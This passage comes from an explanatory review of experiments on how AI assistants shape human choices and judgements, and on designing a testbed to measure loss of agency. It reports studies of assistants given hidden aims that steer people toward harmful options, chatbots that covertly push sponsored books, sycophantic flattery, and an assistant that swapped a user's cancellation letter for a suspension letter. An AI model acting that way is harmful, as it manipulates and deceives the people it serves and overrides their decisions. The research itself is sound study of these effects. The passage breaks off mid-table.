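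Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared three measures in 1,000 simulated environments, each with 50 situations. The measures were empowerment, how much an outcome reveals about the person's goal, and how likely people are to attain whichever goal they pursue. The same situation scored highest on the first two measures in 57.8 per cent of environments, and on the last two in 41.8 per cent. Chance alone would produce a match in 2 per cent, but these environments contained no useless switches or swapped connections, so matches could be much rarer elsewhere.

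They suggest a way to monitor real systems that could also be used in experiments. Researchers would record what each person is trying to achieve, then compare how often people succeed with how often the results would satisfy a goal picked at random. If there are four equally common outcomes, a random goal would be met 25 per cent of the time. People who succeed 90 per cent of the time clearly have some control over the result, but at 25 per cent they may have none. This measure takes people's goals as given, so it can't detect an assistant that has persuaded them to want less.

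In open-ended tasks, researchers must also decide when two options are different. If a changed comma makes a different letter, Ruth has millions of options, or at least 20 bits. She has only three options, or about 1.6 bits, if researchers group the letters by whether they refuse, accept or negotiate.

### Playing chess against a model of oneself

Chess avoids much of this difficulty. Its rules determine every legal move, websites store complete games, and engines (chess programs stronger than any human) can rate each move. *In the Mirror* (2023), a paper from a research event that Mitelut helped to organise, proposes using chess to study agency loss in a feedback loop. People would play repeatedly against a "mirror", an AI model of their own style. The paper predicts that an opponent with the player's weaknesses would reinforce bad habits and narrow the player's range of strategies.

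The mirror would start from Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a human would make rather than the best move. Researchers would train a copy of it on one player's past games until it predicted that player's choices, including mistakes, better than the general model. Earlier models of this kind could identify a player from a sample of games with 98 per cent accuracy. After the player had played the mirror for a while, researchers would train it further on those games, and the player would then face the updated version. The paper leaves the length of this period to be decided by experiment. Players would also face human opponents before and after playing the mirror, so that researchers could measure changes in skill.

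The paper proposes five main measures:

| Measure | How researchers would calculate it | Sign of harm | Another possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blunders | Count moves that cut the estimated chance of winning by over 10 per cent | More blunders | Harder positions |
| Move diversity | Entropy or variance of the moves chosen | Less variety | The player has learned to avoid bad moves |
| Openings | Spread of openings across games | Fewer openings | The mirror always gives the same replies |
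| Model certainty | Entropy of the model's predictions of the player's next move | Lower entropy | The model has seen more games |
| Centipawn loss | Average loss against perfect play, in hundredths of a pawn | Larger loss | Harder positions |

Blunders and centipawn loss measure skill, while the other three measure narrowing, so researchers would need both kinds. If a player's moves become less varied and also worse, that fits the paper's prediction, but if they become less varied and better, the player has probably learned something.

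Model certainty needs the most care because the mirror trains on more of the player's games at each update, so it could become more certain even if the player hasn't changed. Researchers could avoid this by training two new models, one on 500 games from before the experiment and one on 500 from after it, and testing each on other games from the same period. They should also check whether the predictions are right, since a model can be certain and wrong.

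The paper compares players with their earlier selves, so it also needs a control group. The most informative control group would play against mirrors of other people with the same rating. If both groups' play narrowed equally, the cause would be playing against an AI in general rather than against a model of oneself. The effect could also be the opposite of the one predicted, because an opponent that makes a player's own mistakes gives the player practice in punishing them.

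The paper came out of a two-week project that ended before anyone had built a system for updating the mirrors, and it reports no experiment. Personal chess models have since become more practical. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes that 400 earlier personal models beat the general one only for players with at least about 5,000 recorded games, which would rule out most volunteers. Maia4All, introduced in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), adapts a newer version of Maia to a new player by first matching them to similar players it has already learned. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), it can do this with as few as 20 of the player's games.

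According to the same paper, researchers mostly judge such models by how often they predict the right move, which doesn't show whether they vary their play as people do. A mirror that always played its owner's favourite move would vary less than its owner does, so the experiment would exaggerate any narrowing. *Amadeus* (2026) offers a more demanding test. It has models of two people play each other and compares the results with real games between those people that weren't used to train the models.

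### Whether engines narrow human play

Millions of people already train with chess and Go engines, and their games provide evidence of how AI affects human decisions. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. Players also began to depart earlier in the game from every previously recorded sequence of moves. On the study's quality index, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves before AlphaGo, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

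Memorising the AI's recommended moves could produce the same pattern, so Shin and colleagues looked separately at the 60 per cent of moves that differed from the AI's choice. These had also improved. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the AI's recommended sequence, and made better moves later in the game, where positions are almost always new. The players seem to have learned something general from the AI, although the study has no comparison group of professionals without access to it.

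Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found that professional players now keep more unresolved, interdependent fights on the board. The increase began after 2008, several years before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo can't fully explain it. The paper also cites earlier research in which players exposed to AI converged on fewer patterns.

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied amateur chess by following 52,000 Lichess players who could ask an engine to analyse their finished games. Players who used this feature improved more, but the difference disappeared once Riedl and Bogert accounted for motivation. They also treated 42 major updates to the platform as natural experiments and found that AI feedback reduced the diversity of play across the population. These natural experiments are better evidence of cause and effect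 than a comparison of Go before and after 2016.

These findings are compatible, because a population's play can become less varied while each person in it gains options. Suppose ten players each know one opening, different from everyone else's. Each player's entropy is 0, and the population's is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. An engine then teaches everyone the same four openings, which they use equally often. Each player's entropy rises to 2 bits and the population's falls to 2. Nobody has lost agency in this example, so an experiment on agency loss has to measure the variety of each person's moves, not only the group's.

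### Fewer choices, better decisions

An AI can also remove options openly and leave people better able to achieve their goal. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a wildfire-fighting game on a grid of 100 forest tiles. On each turn, players chose one burning tile to extinguish, and the fire then spread at random to neighbouring tiles. The score was the number of healthy tiles left when the fire was out.

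An AI scored every burning tile from 0 to 1 and let players choose only tiles within a set margin of the best score. With a margin of 0.1, for example, tiles scoring 1.00 and 0.95 would be available, while tiles scoring 0.70 and 0.20 would be faded and unavailable. The system gave lower-ranked tiles a small random boost, so the cut-off varied slightly. A margin of 1 left every burning tile available, while 0 left little more than the AI's first choice.

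Players did best with a margin of around 0.1, performing 29.65 per cent better than players with a free choice and 2.31 per cent better than the AI playing alone. The measure was based on how many tiles caught fire, so the first figure means roughly 30 per cent fewer tiles lost. The AI was much better than unaided players, which explains most of the gain over them. The small advantage over the AI suggests that people also contributed by choosing among its best options.

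That small advantage is less certain than the large one. Straitouri and colleagues played 400 games at each of about 40 margins and reported the best result, which is usually partly due to luck. They also compared games at margins from 0.08 to 0.12 with the AI alone and found a statistically significant difference, but they had chosen that range because it performed well. A new set of games at a margin fixed in advance would show whether the advantage is real.

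Players given advice have to decide when to trust it, and people are often bad at this. The wildfire system makes part of that decision for them by removing options the AI rates as poor. A player whose options on a turn are cut from eight tiles to two has lost 2 bits by a simple count. The same player may have gained agency under the formula of Mitelut and colleagues, because f(g) includes the ability to achieve a goal, and the player is now better able to save the forest.

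This works because the players and the AI had the same goal, which the researchers had set. Ruth's employer could defend the three conciliatory drafts in the same way if keeping clients happy were her only aim, but not if she sometimes had good reason to refuse. Straitouri and colleagues recorded how people played and scored, but not whether they felt in control or how well they could play afterwards without the system. They also didn't test what happens when a player wants something that the AI doesn't know about. Researchers could test this by secretly paying some players extra to save one corner of the map. If the AI kept removing the moves that protected that corner, these players would save less of it than players who had the same secret goal but could choose any move, even while their ordinary scores improved.

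## Measuring changes in people's judgements and values

The AI in the wildfire game could take moves away from players, but it couldn't change their goal, because the researchers had set that goal. In ordinary life, an assistant can also change what people believe and want. Researchers have found such changes in how people judge faces, political issues and their own quarrels. Deciding which of these changes are losses of agency is harder, since people also change their minds when someone gives them a good reason.

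### Before, after and without the AI

Someone may follow an AI's advice on one question without changing how they think. To show that an AI changed what people think, researchers measure a judgement before exposing people to the AI and again after taking the AI away. They then ask whether people noticed the influence and whether they stand by their new view once they know about it.

Suppose volunteers rate, from 0 to 100, how much a relative is to blame for a quarrel. Some then discuss the quarrel with an assistant that takes their side, while others only think it over, and both groups rate the blame again. If the average rises from 50 to 62 in the first group and from 50 to 54 in the second, the assistant's effect is 12 − 4 = 8 points, since thinking it over accounts for the other 4.

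The first measurement can distort the second. People may repeat their earlier answer to look consistent, or guess what the study is about and say what they think the researchers want to hear. Researchers can hide the study's purpose by mixing in unrelated questions, or take the first measurement weeks earlier. If they randomly assign people to large groups, they can skip the first measurement, but then they can't tell which people changed.

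### A slight bias that grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad.

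The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were unreliable as well as biased, matching the truth only 63 per cent of the time. When a set gives little clue to the answer people gave, the network is right most often if it guesses the more common answer. To check this, the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3 per cent switched to favour "sad", and its bias was 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of them "sad", it called every set sad.

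Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9 per cent of them sad. They then judged 300 more, and after each one they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's answer for that set. The share of "sad" first answers rose from 50.7 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 per cent in the last. People had therefore picked up the network's bias rather than copied its answers.

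Another 50 people saw answers from human partners, who had called 54.8 per cent of sets sad after seeing the original group's answers. Their own judgements did not drift. But the human partners were less biased than the network, and participants knew their partners were human. Either difference could explain the result, so Glickman and Sharot misled two more groups about whether their partner was human.

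| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "Sad" in first block (per cent) | "Sad" in last block (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | AI | 50.7 | 61.4 |
| AI | Human | 50.5 | 55.3 |
| Human | AI | 49.0 | 54.6 |
| Human | Human | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Human answers made people's judgements drift if they believed the answers came from an AI, so part of the AI's influence came from what people think of AI. Giving an AI's answers more weight may be reasonable, since the network was right 66 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the people it had learned from.

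In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One AI overestimated by 25 points on average, and people's own estimates shifted by about 2 points in the same direction. In a follow-up where people worked only with the biased AI, they overestimated by 5 points. An accurate AI cut people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two AIs influenced people equally by the researchers' measures, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

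These experiments cover only one pass through a feedback loop, with different people at each stage. Nobody trained a second network on answers from the people whose judgements had drifted. People gave their first answers while they were still seeing the AI's answers between rounds, and Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted once they stopped seeing those answers.

Their third experiment comes closer to the full design. People chose which of six faces, varying in race and sex, most likely belonged to a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men, and chose again without the pictures. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent, while in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The pictures therefore added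 about 7 percentage points to that share.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

A writing assistant can influence people without giving them any advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

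Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, those whose autocomplete favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less.

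In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards the side its suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not change. Most people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Neither warning people about the assistant's bias beforehand nor telling them about it immediately afterwards reduced the shift.

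Williams-Ceci suggests several explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the assistant's arguments fresher in mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI shift from drawing ideas from memory to evaluating the AI's ideas, which may help explain the change. If Ruth rejects ten suggestions about why her sister is selfish, she has still spent that time thinking about selfishness. Neither experiment shows whether the new opinions last beyond the session.

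### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to a randomly assigned assistant. One assistant tried to help, another had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

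On emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim, 41.5 per cent when it was also given tactics, and 12.8 per cent when it was neutral. For purchases, the results section gives rates of 61.4, 59.6 and 28.3 per cent, but the abstract gives 35.8 per cent for the neutral assistant. The gap is large with either figure, and the tactics did not widen it. Over three quarters of the people whose assistant was manipulating them still found it helpful.

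Transcripts can't replace measurements of people's judgements and values. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recorded the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Scores from four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed.

People might be more careful when a decision has real consequences. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book that they could actually receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Afterwards, they asked people whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those guesses that were right, or zero for anyone who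 noticed no bias.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book (per cent) | Detection score (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no better than the rest. The persuasive chatbot led about 39 more people in every 100 to pick a sponsored book than the search page did. Labels and a warning reduced this effect only slightly, and the reduction could be due to chance. Hiding the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive but also made the persuasion harder to detect.

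### Flattery

A chatbot can also change people's judgement by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same title).

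After eight rounds, people who used the flattering AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used the other AI, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those with the other AI, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. That willingness is the evidence for "dependence" in the paper's title, but it is far from enough to show that people came to depend on the AI.

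The experiment had no group without an AI, and the non-flattering AI was not neutral. It told one user, for example, that leaving a brother off an invitation list was unjustified. So the gap could have arisen because flattery made people more self-righteous, because criticism made them humbler, or for both reasons.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. Among 1,099 people who each had a single conversation, flattery did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so their result may still hold, but this finding is a reason to suspect that criticism produced some of the gap they found.

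The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, long enough for preferences to change. People who discussed personal matters with a flattering AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the AI. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. People who used the flattering AI spent no less time with others.

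Flattery may matter less in other kinds of decision. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or did not, and then decided. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned opposite ways made decisions that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the AI.

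Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the AI would drive people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn something even from slanted advice and correct for the slant. A more flattering version brought people together less, but still didn't drive them further apart than having no AI did. This is the best evidence on what ordinary flattery does compared with no AI, though sharing money with a stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister.

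Warnings about flattery seem to change what people think of the chatbot more than what they think of themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering AI about their own conflicts. Some saw a banner saying that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the AI slightly less, but felt almost as much in the right as people who saw no banner (d = −0.08, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.03). The banner may still have had a small protective effect.

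### Who holds the decision

People who have changed their minds may still be making their own decisions. One way to check is to find out what they would give up to keep a decision for themselves. Suppose Ruth expects to recover £60 of her deposit if she decides what to write to her landlord, and £70 if the assistant decides. A researcher offers her increasing sums to hand over the decision, and the first she accepts is £15. She would then expect £85 in total instead of £60, so deciding for herself is worth about £25 to her. To give her a reason to answer honestly, the researcher picks one of the offers at random and acts on her answer to it.

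If people who have used the assistant for a month accept at £0, they may care less about deciding, or they may have come to expect more from the assistant. If they now think it would recover £85, control is still worth £85 − £60 = £25 to them. Researchers therefore need to ask people what they expect from each option, as well as their price. A low value for control isn't always a loss, since most people would happily hand over some dull decisions.

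Existing experiments have measured things related to how much people value making their own choices. Salvi and colleagues let people swap their book for $1, which measures the value of the book, not the value of choosing it. Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's willingness to use the same chatbot again, with real consequences for a later task. The more flattering version was slightly less popular, but the chatbot only gave advice, so people still made the decision themselves.

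Another approach is to compare what people decided with what the assistant carried out. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people in which an assistant replaced the cancellation letter that users had requested with one asking for a suspension. Three quarters of the people who got the altered letter sent it. Eleven of them still said they wanted to cancel, so the letter they sent contradicted their stated decision. The others may have changed their minds, accepted the letter as close enough, or adjusted their stated intention to fit what they had sent.

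Later regret or endorsement can help separate these cases. Salvi and colleagues told people which books were sponsored, then again offered them $1 in exchange for their book. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points with each of the three persuasive chatbots, and by 1.2 points with the search page. Only about a third had kept their book the first time, so a 5-point drop means that roughly one in seven of them gave it up. This measure underestimates regret, because people could exchange the book for a dollar but not for the book they would otherwise have chosen.

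Endorsement is weak evidence if the AI has changed the standards people use to judge it. If a year of softly worded drafts from the AI has led Ruth to want only peace, she will approve of the drafts. Researchers can partly guard against this by recording what people want and which kinds of influence they would accept before the experiment begins.

### Persuasion or loss of agency

If Ruth forgives her sister for the missed birthday after her AI assistant points out that her sister was in hospital that day, the assistant has changed Ruth's judgement without reducing her agency. Researchers need to distinguish such changes from those that do reduce agency. They could check whether the new judgement is more accurate, whether the AI disclosed its aim, or whether people endorse the change on reflection.

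Accuracy works as a measure when people judge faces or dots, because the right answer is known. It is little help in deciding whether Ruth should value peace above her deposit. It also doesn't measure how people came to change their minds, so an assistant that frightened Ruth into a true belief would still score well.

Disclosure fits a common philosophical account of manipulation. Shen and colleagues adopt this account, which defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities and steers them away from rational thinking. But a hidden aim can be benevolent, as with the assistants in their experiment that secretly tried to promote the user's well-being. Disclosure also doesn't make influence harmless, since slanted autocomplete changed people's opinions even when they were warned about it. If influence persists despite a warning, people may have been persuaded by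 good reasons, or they may be unable to correct for it.

A warning can also weaken good persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions by persuading them of economists' consensus view. It persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. If researchers counted any influence that shrinks after a warning as manipulation, they would wrongly include this chatbot's truthful corrections.

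Salvi and colleagues' experiment shows that the tests can give different results. Accuracy can't be tested because there is no correct book, and people who had used the persuasive chatbot were about as confident in their choice as the others. The unlabelled chatbot clearly fails the disclosure test, since fewer than one in four people noticed any bias. But it mostly passes the endorsement test, because most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning the truth.

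Under the definition of agency used here, disclosure should count for more than it does in that result. People thought the chatbot was helping them find a book they would like, when it was pursuing a sponsor's aim that they had no chance to consider. Their liking the book makes the harm small, but it doesn't show that they made the choice. To test whether they did, researchers could let everyone choose again from the whole catalogue after the debriefing, without the chatbot. Suppose 40 per cent of the people it had steered picked a different book, compared with 15 per cent of those who had used the search page. That 25-point difference would be a better estimate of how many choices the chatbot had taken over than the 5-point difference in how many people gave up their book for a dollar.

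## Designing a testbed: task, assistant, comparison groups and sample

Most of the experiments so far measured one part of agency in a single session. A testbed can follow the same people for weeks and measure several parts, but each design choice limits what the results can show. Consider a hypothetical game called Island. On each of 12 turns, a player divides ten workers between jobs such as farming, felling trees and replanting, and an AI adviser suggests how to divide them. Felling trees brings in money at once but makes the soil poorer later, so players have to plan ahead.

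| Session | Week | What participants do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Play two practice games, then one game alone; state their aims |
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | Play two games per session with whatever help their group gets |
| 5 | 5 | Play one game alone |
| 6 | 9 | Play one game alone; state their aims again; play a last game in which everyone has an adviser that makes some mistakes |

Session 5 is a withdrawal test, and session 6 checks whether any loss persists. The game with the faulty adviser comes last because playing it earlier would give the control group practice with AI before the final unaided test.

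### Choosing the task

A task with a known best answer lets researchers tell good advice from bad, but it also means they have chosen the goal, as they did in the wildfire game. When participants set their own goals, researchers can see whether those goals change, but not whether following the advice was wise.

Island combines the two. In session 1, each player divides 100 points between two aims, income and woodland, and the software scores that player's games by those weights. Ruth gives 40 points to income and 60 to woodland. The adviser treats the aims as equal unless a player tells it otherwise.

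| Plan | Income | Woodland | Score with equal weights | Score with Ruth's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's | 50 | 70 | 60 | 62 |
| The adviser's | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 |

If researchers scored everyone with equal weights, they would count Ruth's rejection of the adviser's plan as a mistake, even though she was right to reject it given her own aims. Some aims may be easier to achieve than others, so the software converts each score into a share of the best score possible with that player's weights.

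People also improve at a new task just by repeating it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, participants used five clues to put six objects in order. Those who never asked for help went from 2.03 correctly placed objects a minute to 3.86, a rise of 90 per cent in about an hour. An assistant could therefore hold back people's learning and still leave them much better at the task than when they started. For this reason, Island has practice games before the pretest, a new map for each game and a control group.

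Another difficulty with planning games is that the results of a decision arrive late. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed how 26 people played a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. After a bad result, players often changed decisions that had not caused it and blamed the wrong adviser. Island therefore shows income and woodland after every turn. If it showed only a final score, players might keep following bad advice because they couldn't trace the damage, even though they were still using their judgement.

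The naval game also paired its poorly trained advisers with easy games and its well-trained ones with harder games, so the effect of bad advice can't be separated from the effect of an easy game. Island varies advice quality and difficulty independently.

Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee in their experiments, which made skipped problems hard to interpret because people with nothing to lose may not try. Parakh and Feigh paid between $15 and $25 depending on performance. Island pays participants a fee for each session and a bonus based on their score. The bonus gives them a reason to take good advice, so heavy use of the adviser in sessions 2 to 4 is not evidence that they have lost agency.

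### A scripted adviser or a live model

The puzzle experiment used a scripted assistant that always revealed the correct position of one object per request, so differences between groups couldn't come from differences in the quality of the help. But participants couldn't ask it for reasons or tell it what they wanted, and it couldn't flatter them or persuade them to change their goal.

A live model can do all of this. In *The role of (voluntary) large language model use and individual needs*, a preregistered experiment on simulated office work, people used ChatGPT through an interface the researchers controlled. But a live model's answers depend on how each person words a question, and they vary even when the wording is the same, so two people in the same group may get quite different help.

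Companies also replace their models quickly. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied survey participants' use of AI in July and August 2025. By the time they finished their analysis, every major provider had released new models.

Island splits the adviser's job between a conventional program, which works out the best plan for a given set of aims, and a language model, which explains the plan and answers questions about it. Researchers can download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged, so others can repeat the experiment years later. The software blocks any message whose numbers contradict the plan. This design keeps the quality of the plans constant, but conversations can still vary in how persuasive they are, so researchers should save every conversation. Adding a small group that uses a current commercial model would show whether the results also hold for the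 assistants people use.

### Making help a dial

Researchers can also vary how much help people get. In shared control, a person and a machine steer the same device, such as a robotic arm. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, blend the two inputs with a number, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1:

action = (1 − γ) × person's input + γ × machine's input

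The person has full control when γ is 0, and the machine does when γ is 1. If γ is 0.25 and Ruth assigns 8 workers to replanting while the adviser prefers 4, the game assigns (0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × 4) = 7 workers.

Farhadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best value of γ falls as the system's estimate of the person's goal becomes less certain, and rises as the surroundings leave less room for error. Their system therefore adjusts γ as it goes. That makes sense for a robotic arm, but in an experiment it would give more help to people with clear goals, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the help from the effect of having clear goals. An experiment should therefore set γ at random.

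Blending also changes people's actions without asking them, so it tests a loss of control rather than the effect of advice. The puzzle experiment left people in control and varied the price of help, but price is a weak way to control how much help people use. A solved puzzle earned 1 point, and each request cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. People made 6.67 requests on average at the lower price and 3.33 at the higher one, but individuals varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did.

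Island could instead have the adviser offer a plan on none, 4, 8 or all 12 of the turns. This would show whether any loss grows steadily with the amount of help or appears only beyond a certain level. Each setting needs its own group, so this is best left for a second trial, once a first has found a loss.

### What each comparison group isolates

In Island's main AI group, players choose when to open the adviser's plan but must open it before ending their turn. They can then accept, edit or reject it. Making everyone open the plan avoids the problem in the puzzle experiment, where many people with access to help never used it. Each of the other possible groups differs from this one in one way.

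| Comparison group | What differs | What the comparison isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | There is no adviser | The effect of having the adviser at all |
| Human adviser | A person passes on the same plans | The effect of the adviser being an AI |
| Search engine | Players look up information themselves | The effect of getting a finished plan |
| AI that gives hints | The AI asks questions and points out problems | The effect of getting the answer |
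| AI that players can refuse | Players can leave the plan unopened | The effect of having to consult the AI |

If the human adviser gave worse plans than the AI, or took longer over them, the two groups would differ in more than whether their adviser was human. The search group needs a searchable handbook, because no website covers an invented game. When the task involves a real subject, researchers can let this group search the web instead. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which 572 students learned some Esperanto with web browsing only, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and written advice on how to learn from it.

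A group that receives hints is worth including because other trials suggest that the kind of help matters. In another trial that Contractor and Reyes describe, 95 students revised construction engineering. On an unaided test, students who had used AI with structured prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides, while students who had used AI without that structure scored 0.09 higher. In *HelpCoach* (2026), knowledge scores rose by 1.9 points with an assistant that structured how people asked for help, and by 0.3 with an ordinary one.

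The group that can refuse the AI most closely resembles everyday use, but its results are the easiest to misinterpret. As Fan points out, randomly assigning access to AI doesn't randomly assign how people use it. Researchers should therefore compare whole groups rather than compare the people who refused the AI with everyone else.

Small differences in the instructions matter too. In their second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but didn't give the AI group this advice. That difference could account for some of the later gap between the groups. In Island, the instructions are identical except for the lines that describe the help.

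Including all six groups would be expensive, so the first trial has three: no help, the full adviser and the adviser that gives hints. Its two main comparisons are between the full adviser and each of the other groups.

### What to log

Software can record everything a player does, but each record says something about only part of agency.

| Log | Part of agency | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
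| Requests for more advice | Acting without help | Asking may be sensible |
| Time before opening the plan | Acting without help | The player may be doing something else |
| Edits to the plan | Judging for oneself; goals | An edit may be trivial |
| Overrides (rejected plans) | Judging for oneself | The player may be stubborn |
| Variety of plans tried | Real options and goals | Good players drop bad plans |

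No log shows whether people feel in control, so players also rate that after each session.

The puzzle experiment measured "solo share", the fraction of the time on a problem that a person works before requesting help. If Ruth spends 90 seconds on a turn and opens the plan after 60, her solo share is 60 / 90 = 0.67. People with a higher solo share gained more skill. The number of requests was not clearly related to skill gain once the analysis accounted for solo share and starting ability. But participants chose when to ask, so waiting itself may not have caused the gain. Island could test this by making a random half of players wait 60 seconds before they can open the plan.

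Researchers can learn from an override only if they know whether it was justified, so Island scores both plans by the player's own aims. Overrides can also show how quickly people take over when an adviser fails. In the talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, Tamkin (2024) called for research on how easily people can take back control from AI. In the last game, Island counts the turns between the adviser's first mistake and the first time the player overrides a mistake.

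With so many logs, some differences will appear by chance. If researchers test 20 unrelated measures at the 5 per cent level and the adviser has no effect on any of them, they still have a 64 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result. They should preregister the trial. Island's preregistered plan names one main outcome, the unaided score in session 5. It also specifies the two main comparisons, the rules for excluding people and how the analysis will handle those who leave. Researchers can still explore the other logs, but should present what they find as ideas for a later trial.

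### How many people

By convention, researchers plan for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if it is as large as they assume. They also usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, counting differences in either direction. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold, 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power, and d is the effect size. Liu and colleagues report an effect of 0.45 in their first fractions experiment and about 0.20 in the corrected one. Their exclusion rule inflated the first figure. Detecting an effect of 0.45 takes 15.7 / 0.45², or about 78 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.20 takes about 393 per group, five times as many.

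Small studies can therefore reliably detect only large effects. With 26 people per group, as in Shen and Tamkin's programming trial, a study has 80 per cent power only if the true effect is about 0.78 or more. If the true effect were 0.20, such a study would have about an 11 per cent chance of finding it. A significant result would then correctly indicate an effect but greatly overestimate its size, because only an estimate above about 0.55 would count as significant.

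Island plans for an effect of 0.20, and the number it needs per group changes with each further assumption.

| Assumption | People per group |
| --- | --- |
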